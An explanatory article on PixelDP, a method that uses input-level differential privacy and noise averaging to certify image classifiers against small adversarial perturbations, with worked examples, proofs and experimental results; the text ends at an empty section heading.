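# Input-level differential privacy as certified robustness to adversarial examples

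## What are adversarial examples, certified robustness and differential privacy?

Input-level differential privacy makes a machine-learning classifier provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. The operator adds random noise to each input, or to an early layer of the neural network, and bases the prediction on the average output over many noisy runs. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition developed to protect people whose records are in a database, limits how much that average can change when someone alters the input slightly. If the top label leads the others by a wide enough margin, no alteration below a certain size can change the prediction. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced the method as PixelDP in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* and tested it on image classifiers.

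### Adversarial examples and their size

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. It usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier returns a different label. In a classic example, an attacker puts a small sticker that people hardly notice on a stop sign, and a self-driving car mistakes the sign for a yield sign.

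In symbols, the attacker starts from an input x and looks for a perturbation α such that f(x + α) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. The task is trivial without a limit on α, since the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore restrict the size of α, and they usually measure that size with one of four p-norms:

- The 0-norm counts how many values the attacker changed. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
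- The 1-norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and an attacker changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The perturbation is (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), which has a 0-norm of 2, a 1-norm of 0.7, a 2-norm of 0.5 and an ∞-norm of 0.4. If another attacker changes every pixel of the original image by 0.25, some up and some down, the 2-norm is again 0.5, but the 0-norm rises to 4 and the 1-norm to 1, while the ∞-norm drops to 0.25. Which attack is bigger depends on the norm, so a claim of robustness means little unless the norm is specified.

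The norms also correspond to different kinds of attack. A sticker changes a few pixels by as much as the attacker likes, so its 0-norm is small. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel a little, so its ∞-norm is small but its 0-norm is large. The gap between the norms widens with the size of the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. Shifting each by 0.01, which few people would see, gives an ∞-norm of 0.01 but a 2-norm of about 5.2.

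Some alterations do not fit this scheme well. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, changes many pixels by large amounts but leaves the content recognisable. Lecuyer and colleagues exclude such attacks and consider only perturbations with a bounded norm.

### Empirical and certified defences

Most early defences against adversarial examples were empirical, or what Lecuyer and colleagues call "best effort". Their designers ran known attacks against them and reported how often the classifier still gave the right answer. However, a later attack may be better. Researchers proposed model distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another, as a robust defence, and others soon broke it. Another group argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, but a later attack survived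 both changes.

A classifier f is robust on an input x, for perturbations of size L in a given norm, if f(x + α) = f(x) for every α whose norm is at most L. A certified defence proves this for particular inputs. The proof does not depend on any attack algorithm, so it also holds against future attacks of the same size. The certified radius of a prediction is a perturbation size below which the proof rules out any change of label. This radius is conservative, because the prediction may well stay the same under larger perturbations that the proof cannot cover.

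A classifier's certified accuracy at a given threshold is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least that threshold. For example, if a classifier labels four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and mislabels the fifth, with a certified radius of 0.4, its certified accuracy at a threshold of 0 is 80 percent, the same as its ordinary accuracy. It falls to 40 percent at a threshold of 0.25 and 20 percent at 0.5. The mislabelled image never counts, however large its radius, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

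Accuracy under a known attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack of that size, since a better attack could reduce accuracy further. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the same quantity. Like any figure from a test set, it may not hold in practice, because the images a system receives in use may differ from those in the test. An operator can also use certificates for individual predictions, letting the system act only on those with a large enough certified radius and passing the rest to a person.

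Several certified defences existed before Lecuyer and colleagues wrote their paper. The proofs for these defences tended to depend on internal details of the network, such as its architecture and the type of activation function, and their designers had evaluated them only on small networks and datasets. Differential privacy offers a proof that avoids this problem by treating most of the network as a black box.

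### Differential privacy for a database

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients who have diabetes. This number is the answer to a counting query, a question about how many records in a database have some property. Someone who already knows the condition of every patient but one could subtract the known cases from the exact count and learn whether the last patient has diabetes. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to the count before publishing it, and differential privacy is a standard for judging whether the noise is enough.

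Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits the ratio by which a probability can change, and δ allows a small additional difference. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. Either neighbour can be d, so the inequality limits changes in both directions. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, an outcome that has a probability of 0.50 on one database has a probability between about 0.44 and 0.56 on every neighbouring database. An observer of the hospital's published figure therefore reaches much the same conclusions whether or not the database includes a particular patient's record. If the figure shows that diabetes is common in the hospital, the observer still has reason to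 think this patient is more likely to have it, but the figure would have given nearly the same reason without the patient's record.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards institute.

### From differing records to distances

Under the standard definition of differential privacy, two inputs count as close if they differ in a single record, however much that record changes. Images require a finer measure of difference, because an attacker may change every pixel at once by amounts too small to see.

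Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics*, developed the necessary generalisation. They began with a consequence of the ordinary definition in the case δ = 0. If two databases differ in h records, a chain of h single-record changes leads from one to the other, and each link in the chain multiplies the permitted ratio of probabilities by e^ε. The ratio for the whole chain is at most e^(εh). The number h is itself a distance between databases, the Hamming distance, and nothing in the definition depends on using that distance in particular. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues replaced εh with an arbitrary metric d(x, x′) and required that

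P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(d(x, x′)) · P[M(x′) ∈ S]

for all x and x′. The inputs no longer have to be databases. One of their examples is a person's location. It may be acceptable to reveal that someone is in Paris rather than New York, but not where in Paris, and a guarantee that weakens with geographical distance expresses this wish directly. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues were not the first to put other metrics into the definition. They credit earlier work on programming languages, and work on fairness that used a metric to require similar treatment for similar people.

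Lecuyer and colleagues use a version that keeps δ. They call two inputs neighbours if they lie within distance 1 of each other in a chosen metric, and they require the original (ε, δ) inequality to hold for all such pairs. The metric can be a p-norm, and its unit can be chosen so that "within distance 1" means "within a perturbation of size L".

### How much noise is enough

The amount of noise depends on how strongly the computation reacts to its input. Let g be the computation that takes place before the noise. Its sensitivity is the largest possible change in its output per unit of change in its input:

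Δ_{p,q} = max over x ≠ x′ of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p.

The index p denotes the input norm and q the output norm. The count of diabetic patients has a sensitivity of 1, because changing one record moves the count by at most 1. When both norms are the same, a function that returns an image unchanged also has a sensitivity of 1, and one that doubles every pixel value has a sensitivity of 2.

The Laplace mechanism computes g(x) and adds independent noise from a Laplace distribution to each coordinate. The density of this distribution falls off as e^(−|z|/b), where b sets its width. Moving the centre of the distribution by some distance changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(distance/b). With several coordinates the factors multiply, so the distances add up, and the relevant total is the 1-norm of the change in g. A perturbation of size L can move g by at most Δ_{p,1}·L.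 Setting b = Δ_{p,1}·L/ε therefore keeps the factor at or below e^ε. Since the standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is √2 times b, the noise has standard deviation

σ = √2 · Δ_{p,1} · L / ε,

and the result satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy. For the hospital, with L equal to one record and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation comes to about 14 patients. That is tolerable in a count of 10,000 and ruinous in a count of 20.

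The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. In its classical form the standard deviation is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ_{p,2} · L / ε,

which gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, provided that ε ≤ 1. Here δ cannot be zero. When the centre of a normal distribution moves, the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new densities keeps growing towards the tails, so no finite ε covers every possible draw. The slack δ absorbs the rare draws that fall outside the limit.

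In exchange, the Gaussian mechanism needs only the 2-norm of the change in g, which matters a great deal for images. If the attacker's budget is a 2-norm and the noise is added directly to the pixels, the 2-norm sensitivity is 1. The 1-norm sensitivity is the square root of the number of values, about 518 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, and Laplace noise would have to grow in proportion. With Gaussian noise, L = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.31 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which already makes the image very grainy.

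The condition ε ≤ 1 matters because the classical formula can give too little noise when ε is large. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) proves that for large ε, and for any δ of practical interest, Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of at least Δ/√(2ε), where Δ is the largest 2-norm change in g between neighbours. The classical formula shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/ε. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 100, it gives about 0.048Δ, but the true minimum is at least 0.071Δ, so the guarantee would be false. As ε approaches zero, the formula's standard deviation grows without limit, although Δ/(2δ) is enough even for ε = 0.

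Balle and Wang replaced the formula with an exact test. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for any ε ≥ 0, if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. A computer can find the smallest σ that passes the test by a simple search. In their experiments this removed at least a third of the noise variance that the classical formula prescribes. PixelDP uses the classical formula, and with it the limit on ε.

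### Post-processing and group privacy

Two further properties make differential privacy useful for defending a neural network. Under the post-processing rule, any computation on a private output is private with the same ε and δ, as long as it does not use the original input again. If h is the later computation, then h(M(x)) lands in a set S exactly when M(x) lands in the set of values that h maps into S, and the privacy inequality already covers that set. The guarantee therefore holds even when h is an unanalysed network with many millions of parameters.

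Group privacy extends a guarantee from small differences to larger ones. If an algorithm satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy for a change in one record, it satisfies (kε, 0)-differential privacy for a change in k records, by the chain argument above. If δ is positive, the guarantee weakens further, because δ grows to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. The same reasoning applies to perturbations, because a perturbation of size 2L can be split into two of size L.

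For Gaussian noise, the mechanism's own formula gives a better result than the general rule. If σ and δ are fixed, doubling L doubles ε, provided the new ε is no greater than 1. A guarantee of (0.4, 0.01) at size L becomes (0.8, 0.01) at size 2L, whereas the general rule would also raise δ to about 0.03. One noise level thus provides a range of guarantees that weaken as the perturbation grows, and a defender can look for the largest perturbation at which the guarantee still protects a given prediction.

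### An image as a database

Most earlier work on differential privacy in machine learning treated the training set as the database, to keep a trained model from revealing its training examples. This is record-level differential privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues instead treated a single image given to the trained classifier as the database, with its pixels as the records and the list of label scores as the private output.

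Under the 0-norm the analogy is exact, because an attacker who changes up to k pixels has changed up to k records. For the other norms, the metric version of the definition applies, and two images are neighbours if the perturbation between them is small enough. The defender adds noise to make a stop sign and the same stop sign with slightly altered pixels produce nearly the same distribution of scores, not to keep the image secret.

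## Why does differential privacy over an input make the prediction on it robust?

Differential privacy limits how much a slight change to the input can shift the distribution of a classifier's scores. But the classifier returns a label, and even a small shift can change the label if the top two scores are close. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that the average score of each label changes little, then worked out how far ahead the top label's average score must be to remain the highest after any such change.

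The noisy classifier gives label k the score A_k(x) on input x. This score varies from run to run because the noise does, and E[A_k(x)] is its average over the noise. We write α for any perturbation small enough for the (ε, δ) guarantee to cover.

### The average score changes little

For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x + α)] + δ.

This looks like the definition of differential privacy with averages in place of probabilities, and the proof converts the probabilities into averages. If the score A_k(x) always lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the area under the curve P[A_k(x) > t] from t = 0 to t = 1. Suppose a label scores 0.9 in half of all runs and 0.3 in the other half, for an average of 0.6. The probability that the score exceeds t is 1 while t is below 0.3, then one half until t reaches 0.9, then 0. The area is therefore 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, the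 same as the average.

"The score exceeds t" is an event like any other, so the privacy inequality holds for it at every t:

P[A_k(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · P[A_k(x + α) > t] + δ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the two probabilities into averages. The constant δ stays δ because the interval has length 1. If the scores ranged from 0 to b, the last term would be bδ.

The inequality also holds with x and x + α swapped, since each is a neighbour of the other. The average score on the altered input therefore lies between (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε and e^ε · E[A_k(x)] + δ.

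Lecuyer and colleagues call this property "rather obvious" but say that nobody had stated it before. Privacy theorists had already used the same inequality, at least for δ = 0, to argue that taking part in a survey can change a person's expected future welfare by a factor of at most e^ε.

### From stable averages to a stable label

Let k be the label with the highest average score on x, and i any other label. At worst, the perturbation lowers the average for k as far as the bound allows and raises the average for i as far as the bound allows. Label k still wins if

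(E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε > e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

Multiplying by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the PixelDP robustness condition:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max over i ≠ k of E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor e^(2ε) is the product of one e^ε from the bound on how far the top label's score can fall and another from the bound on how far a rival's score can rise. The plain δ comes from the first bound. The term e^ε · δ is the δ from the second bound after multiplying both sides of the inequality by e^ε. Checking the runner-up is enough because the scores of lower-ranked labels have smaller upper bounds. Several later works restate the result, including *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, which gives it the heading "Private score margin implies robustness".

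If ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01, and the two highest average scores are 0.80 and 0.15, the threshold is 2.718 × 0.15 + 2.649 × 0.01, or about 0.43, and 0.80 is well above it. After the worst permitted perturbation, the top label still averages at least about 0.48, and the runner-up at most about 0.26. With scores of 0.70 and 0.25, the threshold rises to about 0.706, and 0.70 is just below it. The top label could then fall to 0.419 while the runner-up rises to 0.422.

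A prediction that fails the test may still be robust, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, partly because the proof never uses the fact that the scores add up to 1.

The condition also gives a certified radius. For the scores 0.80 and 0.15, with δ still at 0.01, it holds for any ε up to about 0.82. Under Gaussian noise of fixed strength, ε grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so the prediction is safe against perturbations up to about 1.6 times the size at which ε was 0.5.

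### What the classifier must satisfy

The scores need an upper limit whenever δ is positive. For example, a classifier might always give a label a score of 0 on one image, but on a neighbouring image give it 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining run. The two distributions satisfy the privacy inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, yet the average score rises from 0 to 10. Ordinary classification scores avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 1. Simple votes do too, since each run gives 1 to the winning label and 0 to every other label, which makes a label's average score the probability that it wins a run.

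The prediction also has to come from the average. Suppose the classifier votes in this way, with averages of 0.80 and 0.15. The condition holds, but a single run still returns a label other than the top one with probability 0.2, even on an unaltered image. The certificate therefore applies only to the smoothed classifier, which returns the label with the highest average score. It does not cover the base classifier, the ordinary network that processes each noisy copy, which may be as easy to fool as any other network when run without noise. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a deep network, so PixelDP estimates it from many runs and allows for the sampling error.

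The average score is not private. It is a fixed function of the image, so someone who saw its exact value could often tell which of two neighbouring images had produced it. This would be a serious flaw in a system for protecting patients, where each further noisy answer about the same records reduces the patients' privacy. Here the defender has no secret to keep and only wants the average to be stable, so the number of runs can grow without weakening the bound.

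Finally, the raw input must not reach the later layers by another route, because the post-processing rule protects only a computation that uses the noisy values alone. Many image networks contain skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past several others to a later one. The proof still applies if a skip connection lies wholly before or wholly after the noise. It no longer applies if the connection starts before the noise and ends after it, because the network could then use the unprotected values instead of the noisy ones. Less obvious routes also invalidate the proof, such as a program that uses the clean image to choose between a network for daytime scenes and one for night-time scenes.

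### What δ means in a certificate

In privacy work, people often read δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy but publishes a random fraction δ of the records in a database in full. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 patients, it would release 100 complete medical records. A common rule of thumb is therefore to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

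The prediction depends on the average score over all runs, whereas δ concerns what can happen in a single run, so a δ of 0.01 does not mean that one certified prediction in a hundred may be unsafe. Suppose a deliberately bad defence passes the unprotected image to the network with probability 0.01 and a blank image otherwise. The attacker then has complete control of the score in one run out of a hundred, but can at most move that score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which changes the average by 0.01. The robustness condition already allows for this change. Lecuyer and colleagues accordingly describe the test as exact for any δ, with no failure probability. Error is possible only when the operator estimates the averages from a limited number of runs.

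A larger δ requires a larger margin. At ε = 0.5, a δ of 0.01 adds about 0.026 to the threshold and a δ of 0.1 adds about 0.26. When δ is about 0.38 or more, no prediction can pass, because the threshold exceeds 1 even if the runner-up's score is 0.

Reading δ as a failure probability is not quite right in privacy either. Canonne considers the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities on two neighbouring inputs. If this logarithm exceeds ε with probability at most δ, then (ε, δ)-differential privacy follows, but the converse does not hold. He adds that the methods in actual use do not fail suddenly and totally. With Gaussian noise, for instance, the logarithm passes ε gradually as the draws become rarer. The proof of the certificate does not depend on these distinctions, because it uses only the original inequality.

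### Outputs that can be negative

Regression networks predict a number instead of a label, such as a steering angle that is negative to the left and positive to the right. The expected-output bound as it stands fails for these networks. For example, an algorithm that returns −1 for every input is perfectly private, but with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 the bound would require −1 to be at most −1.65. The bound fails because its proof calculates the expected output as the area under the curve from t = 0 upwards, which leaves out negative values.

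An earlier version of the paper by Lecuyer and colleagues contained an incorrect claim about negative outputs, which they corrected in an appendix. The mistake did not affect their classification results, where all scores lie between 0 and 1. The corrected version splits the output A into a positive part, A₊ = max(0, A), and a negative part, A₋ = −min(0, A). Neither part is ever below zero, so the original bound applies to each. If the output lies between a and b, with a ≤ 0 ≤ b, then

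E[A(x + α)] ≤ e^ε · E[A₊(x)] − e^(−ε) · E[A₋(x)] + bδ − e^(−ε)aδ,

E[A(x + α)] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[A₊(x)] − e^ε · E[A₋(x)] − e^(−ε)bδ + aδ.

The upper limit is calculated with the positive part as large and the negative part as small as differential privacy permits, and the lower limit with the reverse. Suppose the output lies between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If the positive part averages 0.5 and the negative part 0.3, the prediction is 0.2, and no permitted perturbation can move it outside the range from about 0.10 to 0.30. If the positive part averages 0.2 and the negative part 0, the prediction is again 0.2, but the range is only about 0.16 to 0.24. The operator therefore has to estimate the two parts separately, because the guarantee can't be calculated from the overall average alone.

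A network whose output is unbounded needs a guarantee with δ = 0, which Laplace noise can provide. Alternatively, the operator can clip the output to a wide range and choose a δ small enough for that range.

### Why the rest of the network does not matter

The proof makes no assumptions about the layers after the noise. Post-processing preserves differential privacy whatever these layers compute, and the only outputs the robustness condition uses are their average scores. The operator could replace these layers with another network and use the same formula after measuring the scores again.

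Other certified defences analyse the network itself to work out how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation. A simple way is to multiply the layers' sensitivities. If each of 20 layers can at most double the size of a change, the product is about a million, so a perturbation of size 0.1 might in theory grow to 100,000. The true effect is usually far smaller, because the directions that one layer stretches most are seldom those that the next layer stretches most. More refined methods give tighter limits, but they need a rule for every type of layer and more computation as the network grows. PixelDP needs this kind of analysis only for the layers before the noise, and there are none if the noise is added directly to the pixels.

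*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reported that every existing method for certifying neural networks themselves had trouble with networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It presented averaging under noise as a way to avoid this problem, because the certificate then applies to the average of many runs of the network rather than to the network itself. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same expected-output bound to vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another.

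However, the condition requires a margin that has to come from training rather than from the proof. An accurate network trained only on clean images may fail the condition, because noise can scatter its scores so widely that no label has the necessary lead.

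## How does PixelDP work, and what did it certify?

PixelDP adds a layer of random noise to a network, trains the network with the noise in place, and turns the average scores of many noisy runs into a certified radius. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues tested the method on three small-image datasets in *On the Connection between Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (2018), an early version of their paper. The final version extended it to ImageNet, for which no earlier defence had offered a guarantee.

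### Where the noise goes

The designer first chooses where to put the noise layer. The proof requires knowing the sensitivity of every computation before that layer, but nothing about the computations after it. Lecuyer and colleagues considered four placements.

The simplest option is to add noise to the image itself. No computation comes before the noise, so the sensitivity is 1 for both Laplace noise against 1-norm attacks and Gaussian noise against 2-norm attacks.

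The noise can also go after the first layer. In most image networks this layer is a convolution, which slides small grids of weights over the image and records a weighted sum at each position. A convolution is linear, so a large matrix W can represent it. Its sensitivity is then a matrix norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a perturbation:

‖W‖_{p,q} = max over x ≠ 0 of ‖Wx‖_q / ‖x‖_p.

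This is easy to calculate for the norms that PixelDP needs most. ‖W‖_{1,1} is the largest 1-norm of any column of W, and ‖W‖_{1,2} is the largest 2-norm of any column. ‖W‖_{2,2} is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's Euclidean length.

Suppose a layer reads two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 3x₁ and 4x₁ + 5x₂. The columns of its matrix W are (3, 4) and (0, 5). If an attacker can change the input by at most 1 in the 1-norm and changes only the first pixel, the output changes by (3, 4), which has a 1-norm of 7 and a 2-norm of 5. Changing only the second pixel gives 5 in both norms, so ‖W‖_{1,1} is 7 and ‖W‖_{1,2} is 5. If the limit of 1 is instead on the 2-norm, the attacker can change the output more by changing both pixels. Raising each by about 0.71 changes the output by roughly (2.1, 6.4), whose 2-norm of about 6.7 is the largest singular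 value of W.

Designers can also place the noise deeper in the network and bound the sensitivity by multiplying the sensitivities of the layers before it. Some layers, such as the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero, have a sensitivity of 1 and leave this product unchanged. Each of the other layers makes the bound looser, and batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values, does not seem to allow a useful bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

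Their networks for small images standardised each image before the first layer, which caused a similar problem because the sensitivity of this step depends on the image. They removed the step, and the undefended networks also became slightly more accurate.

### A separate network for the noise

The fourth option puts the noise in a separate network in front of the classifier. This network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input and is often used to clean up noisy data. Lecuyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a PixelDP noise layer and passed its output to an ordinary classifier. The classifier runs after the noise is added, so the post-processing rule covers it.

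Autoencoders are usually much smaller than classifiers and quicker to train, which made the ImageNet experiment practical. The classifier was Inception-v3, a network with 48 layers and 23 million parameters that Google had already trained and released. The autoencoder had three convolution layers, with the noise added after the first. Once the autoencoder was trained, the researchers froze it and trained Inception-v3 on the autoencoder's output for another 20,000 steps. They did not have to change the structure of Inception-v3 or analyse any of its layers.

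Lecuyer and colleagues also suggested, as future work, that a dataset's curator could train several such autoencoders, each for a different noise level, and publish them with the data. Anyone who trained a classifier on that data could put one in front of it, whatever the task or type of network. The share of predictions with a useful certificate would still depend on the classifier, which has to produce the margin between the top two scores. Other researchers later built much stronger denoisers on the same principle.

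### Training with noise

The amount of noise depends on the attack bound L for which the designer builds the network, and on ε and δ. The main experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With a sensitivity of 1 and L = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/0.05)) × 0.1 ≈ 0.25.

The noise's standard deviation is proportional to L, reaching about 0.76 at L = 0.3 and 2.5 at L = 1. Both are large for data on a scale from 0 to 1. L sets only the noise level, and the certified radius of a particular prediction may be smaller or larger than L.

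Adding a noise layer to an already trained network makes its accuracy drop sharply, so PixelDP keeps the layer active throughout training. The layer adds one new draw of noise each time the network processes a training image. The loss function and training algorithm are the same as for the original network.

If the noise comes after the first layer, training tends to weaken the guarantee. Suppose the first layer's weights double while the noise stays the same. The second layer's weights can halve to compensate, and the noise is then half as strong relative to the image. This makes the training task easier, so training tends to increase the first layer's weights. But doubling those weights also doubles the sensitivity, so a guarantee that held for perturbations up to size 0.1 now holds only up to 0.05.

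PixelDP prevents this by limiting the sensitivity of the first layer, usually to 1. For 1-norm attacks, it divides each column of the matrix by its 2-norm. In the two-pixel example, both columns have a 2-norm of 5, so they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). This reduces ‖W‖_{1,2} to 1, but the largest singular value is still about 1.34, so a 2-norm attacker could exceed the limit. For 2-norm attacks, PixelDP instead applies a projection from an earlier method, Parseval networks, after each training step. The projection adjusts the matrix so that its singular values are 1, so the matrix cannot lengthen any perturbation. The layers after the noise don't need this restriction.

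### From noisy runs to a certified radius

At prediction time, PixelDP runs the network many times on the same image, with new noise each time, and averages the scores. The measured averages differ somewhat from the true ones because the number of runs is finite. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random values, limits this error. With n runs and K labels, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every measured average is within

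t = √(ln(2K/0.05) / (2n))

of its true value. The number of labels appears because the bounds for all labels have to hold at once. For 10 labels and 300 runs, t is about 0.10. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. A calculation in the slides for a 2019 talk on PixelDP by Lecuyer and colleagues shows how quickly the number grows: with 10 labels, it takes about 1,500 runs to identify the top label with 99 percent confidence when it leads by 0.1.

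PixelDP then applies the robustness condition to the lowest plausible average for the top label and the highest plausible average for any other label. Suppose the top label averages 0.92 over 300 runs and the runner-up averages 0.04. With an error of 0.10, the lower bound for the top label is 0.82 and the upper bound for the runner-up is 0.14.

The last step is to find the largest perturbation for which the condition holds. The noise level is now fixed, so for each choice of ε and δ the Gaussian formula gives the size of perturbation that the guarantee covers. With a sensitivity of 1, this size is

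L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), with ε ≤ 1.

Raising ε or δ increases L, but it also increases the margin the scores must have. PixelDP can therefore choose the pair that allows the largest perturbation. In the example, with σ = 0.25, setting ε to 0.5 allows a δ of up to about 0.17, which gives a radius of 0.063. The best choice is near ε = 0.76 and δ = 0.057, which gives a radius of about 0.078. Above ε = 0.88, the condition fails for every δ. AIJack, a software library with a later implementation of PixelDP, searches for this pair by stepping through values of δ from 0.001 to just under 0.3 and adjusting ε between 0 and 1.

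If the operator knew that the true averages were exactly 0.92 and 0.04, the certified radius would be about 0.127. Accounting for sampling error therefore reduces this prediction's radius by more than a third.

Laplace noise makes the search unnecessary, because δ is 0 and the condition can be solved directly. The largest certifiable 1-norm perturbation is

L = σ · ln(lower bound / upper bound) / (2√2 · Δ_{1,1}).

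For a network built with ε = 1 and L = 0.1, σ is about 0.14, and the bounds 0.82 and 0.14 give a radius of about 0.088. Lecuyer and colleagues include a √2 in their noise formula but omit it when they describe the search. Following that description literally would give a radius of 0.125, which is 41 percent too large. The calculation in AIJack agrees with the noise formula.

Because of the sampling step, the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 95 percent, instead of with certainty. Unlucky noise has a small chance of making a fragile prediction look robust. An attacker can increase that chance only by submitting the same altered image many times or by controlling the source of randomness. The operator can make the chance as small as desired with more runs.

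### What the noise did to ordinary accuracy

The experiments covered ImageNet and four public collections of smaller images:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with small colour images in 10 and 100 categories.
- SVHN, with house numbers from Google Street View.
- MNIST, with handwritten digits in black and white.

Lecuyer and colleagues used a 28-layer wide residual network with skip connections and 36 million parameters for the CIFAR and SVHN images, and a small convolutional network for MNIST. They added the noise after the first convolution in these networks. The table gives the percentage of unaltered test images that each network labelled correctly, for defences against 2-norm attacks.

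| Attack bound L | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| 0.03 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 73.4 | not tested |
| 0.1 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| 0.3 | 98.2 | 79.6 | 70.9 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| 1.0 | 11.0 | 28.2 | 44.3 | 22.1 | 37.7 |

At L = 0.1, PixelDP barely reduced accuracy on MNIST, but reduced it by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 16.2 on CIFAR-100. At L = 1.0, every network lost at least half of its accuracy, and the MNIST network did about as well as random guessing among ten digits.

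### Certified accuracy

On ImageNet, the network built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59 percent at a 2-norm of 0.09. The 2019 slides by Lecuyer and colleagues give rounded figures for two of the ImageNet networks, labeled 0.25 and 0.75. These labels appear to be the noise levels of the networks built for L = 0.1 and L = 0.3.

| ImageNet network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.05 (%) | Certified at 0.1 (%) | Certified at 0.2 (%) |
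|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.1 | 68 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| L = 0.3 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 40 |

The network with less noise has higher certified accuracy at small perturbation sizes, but its certified accuracy then drops abruptly to zero because the noise level limits the certified radius even for a perfect prediction. If the top label has an average score of exactly 1 and every other label 0, the condition reduces to (1 + e^ε)δ < 1. At ε = 1, the highest value for which the classical Gaussian formula is valid, δ must be below about 0.27. This limits the radius to about 1.45 times the L for which the designer built the network, or 0.145 for L = 0.1. Sampling error lowers that limit further, to about 0.099 if the error on each score is 0.10.

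On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy against attacks of size up to 0.03, and the network built for L = 0.1 was better beyond that. The network built for L = 0.3 overtook it above 0.14, close to the theoretical limit of the L = 0.1 network. An operator therefore has to decide before training which attack size matters most.

As far as Lecuyer and colleagues knew, these were the first robustness certificates for a network and dataset this large. Wong and Kolter, who had developed one of the leading earlier methods, acknowledged that parts of it would be "completely infeasible" on ImageNet.

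Previous defences also used random noise, but without a comparable guarantee. Some did not adjust the noise to the sensitivity of the earlier layers, and attackers broke defences that used too little noise. Another defence added noise to every layer and averaged the predictions of several copies of the network, which improved robustness in tests but gave no certificate. PixelDP needs noise at only one layer, provided there is enough noise.

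However, the certified perturbations were very small. A 2-norm of 0.1, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an ImageNet image, changes each value by about 0.0002, roughly a twentieth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The attacker could instead concentrate the whole change on one value and shift it by a tenth of its range. In an example from the slides by Lecuyer and colleagues, an attack with a 2-norm of 0.52 makes the undefended Inception-v3 mistake a giant panda for a teddy bear. The ImageNet network built for L = 0.3 cannot certify any prediction at that size, since its theoretical limit is about 0.43.

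### Counting votes or averaging scores

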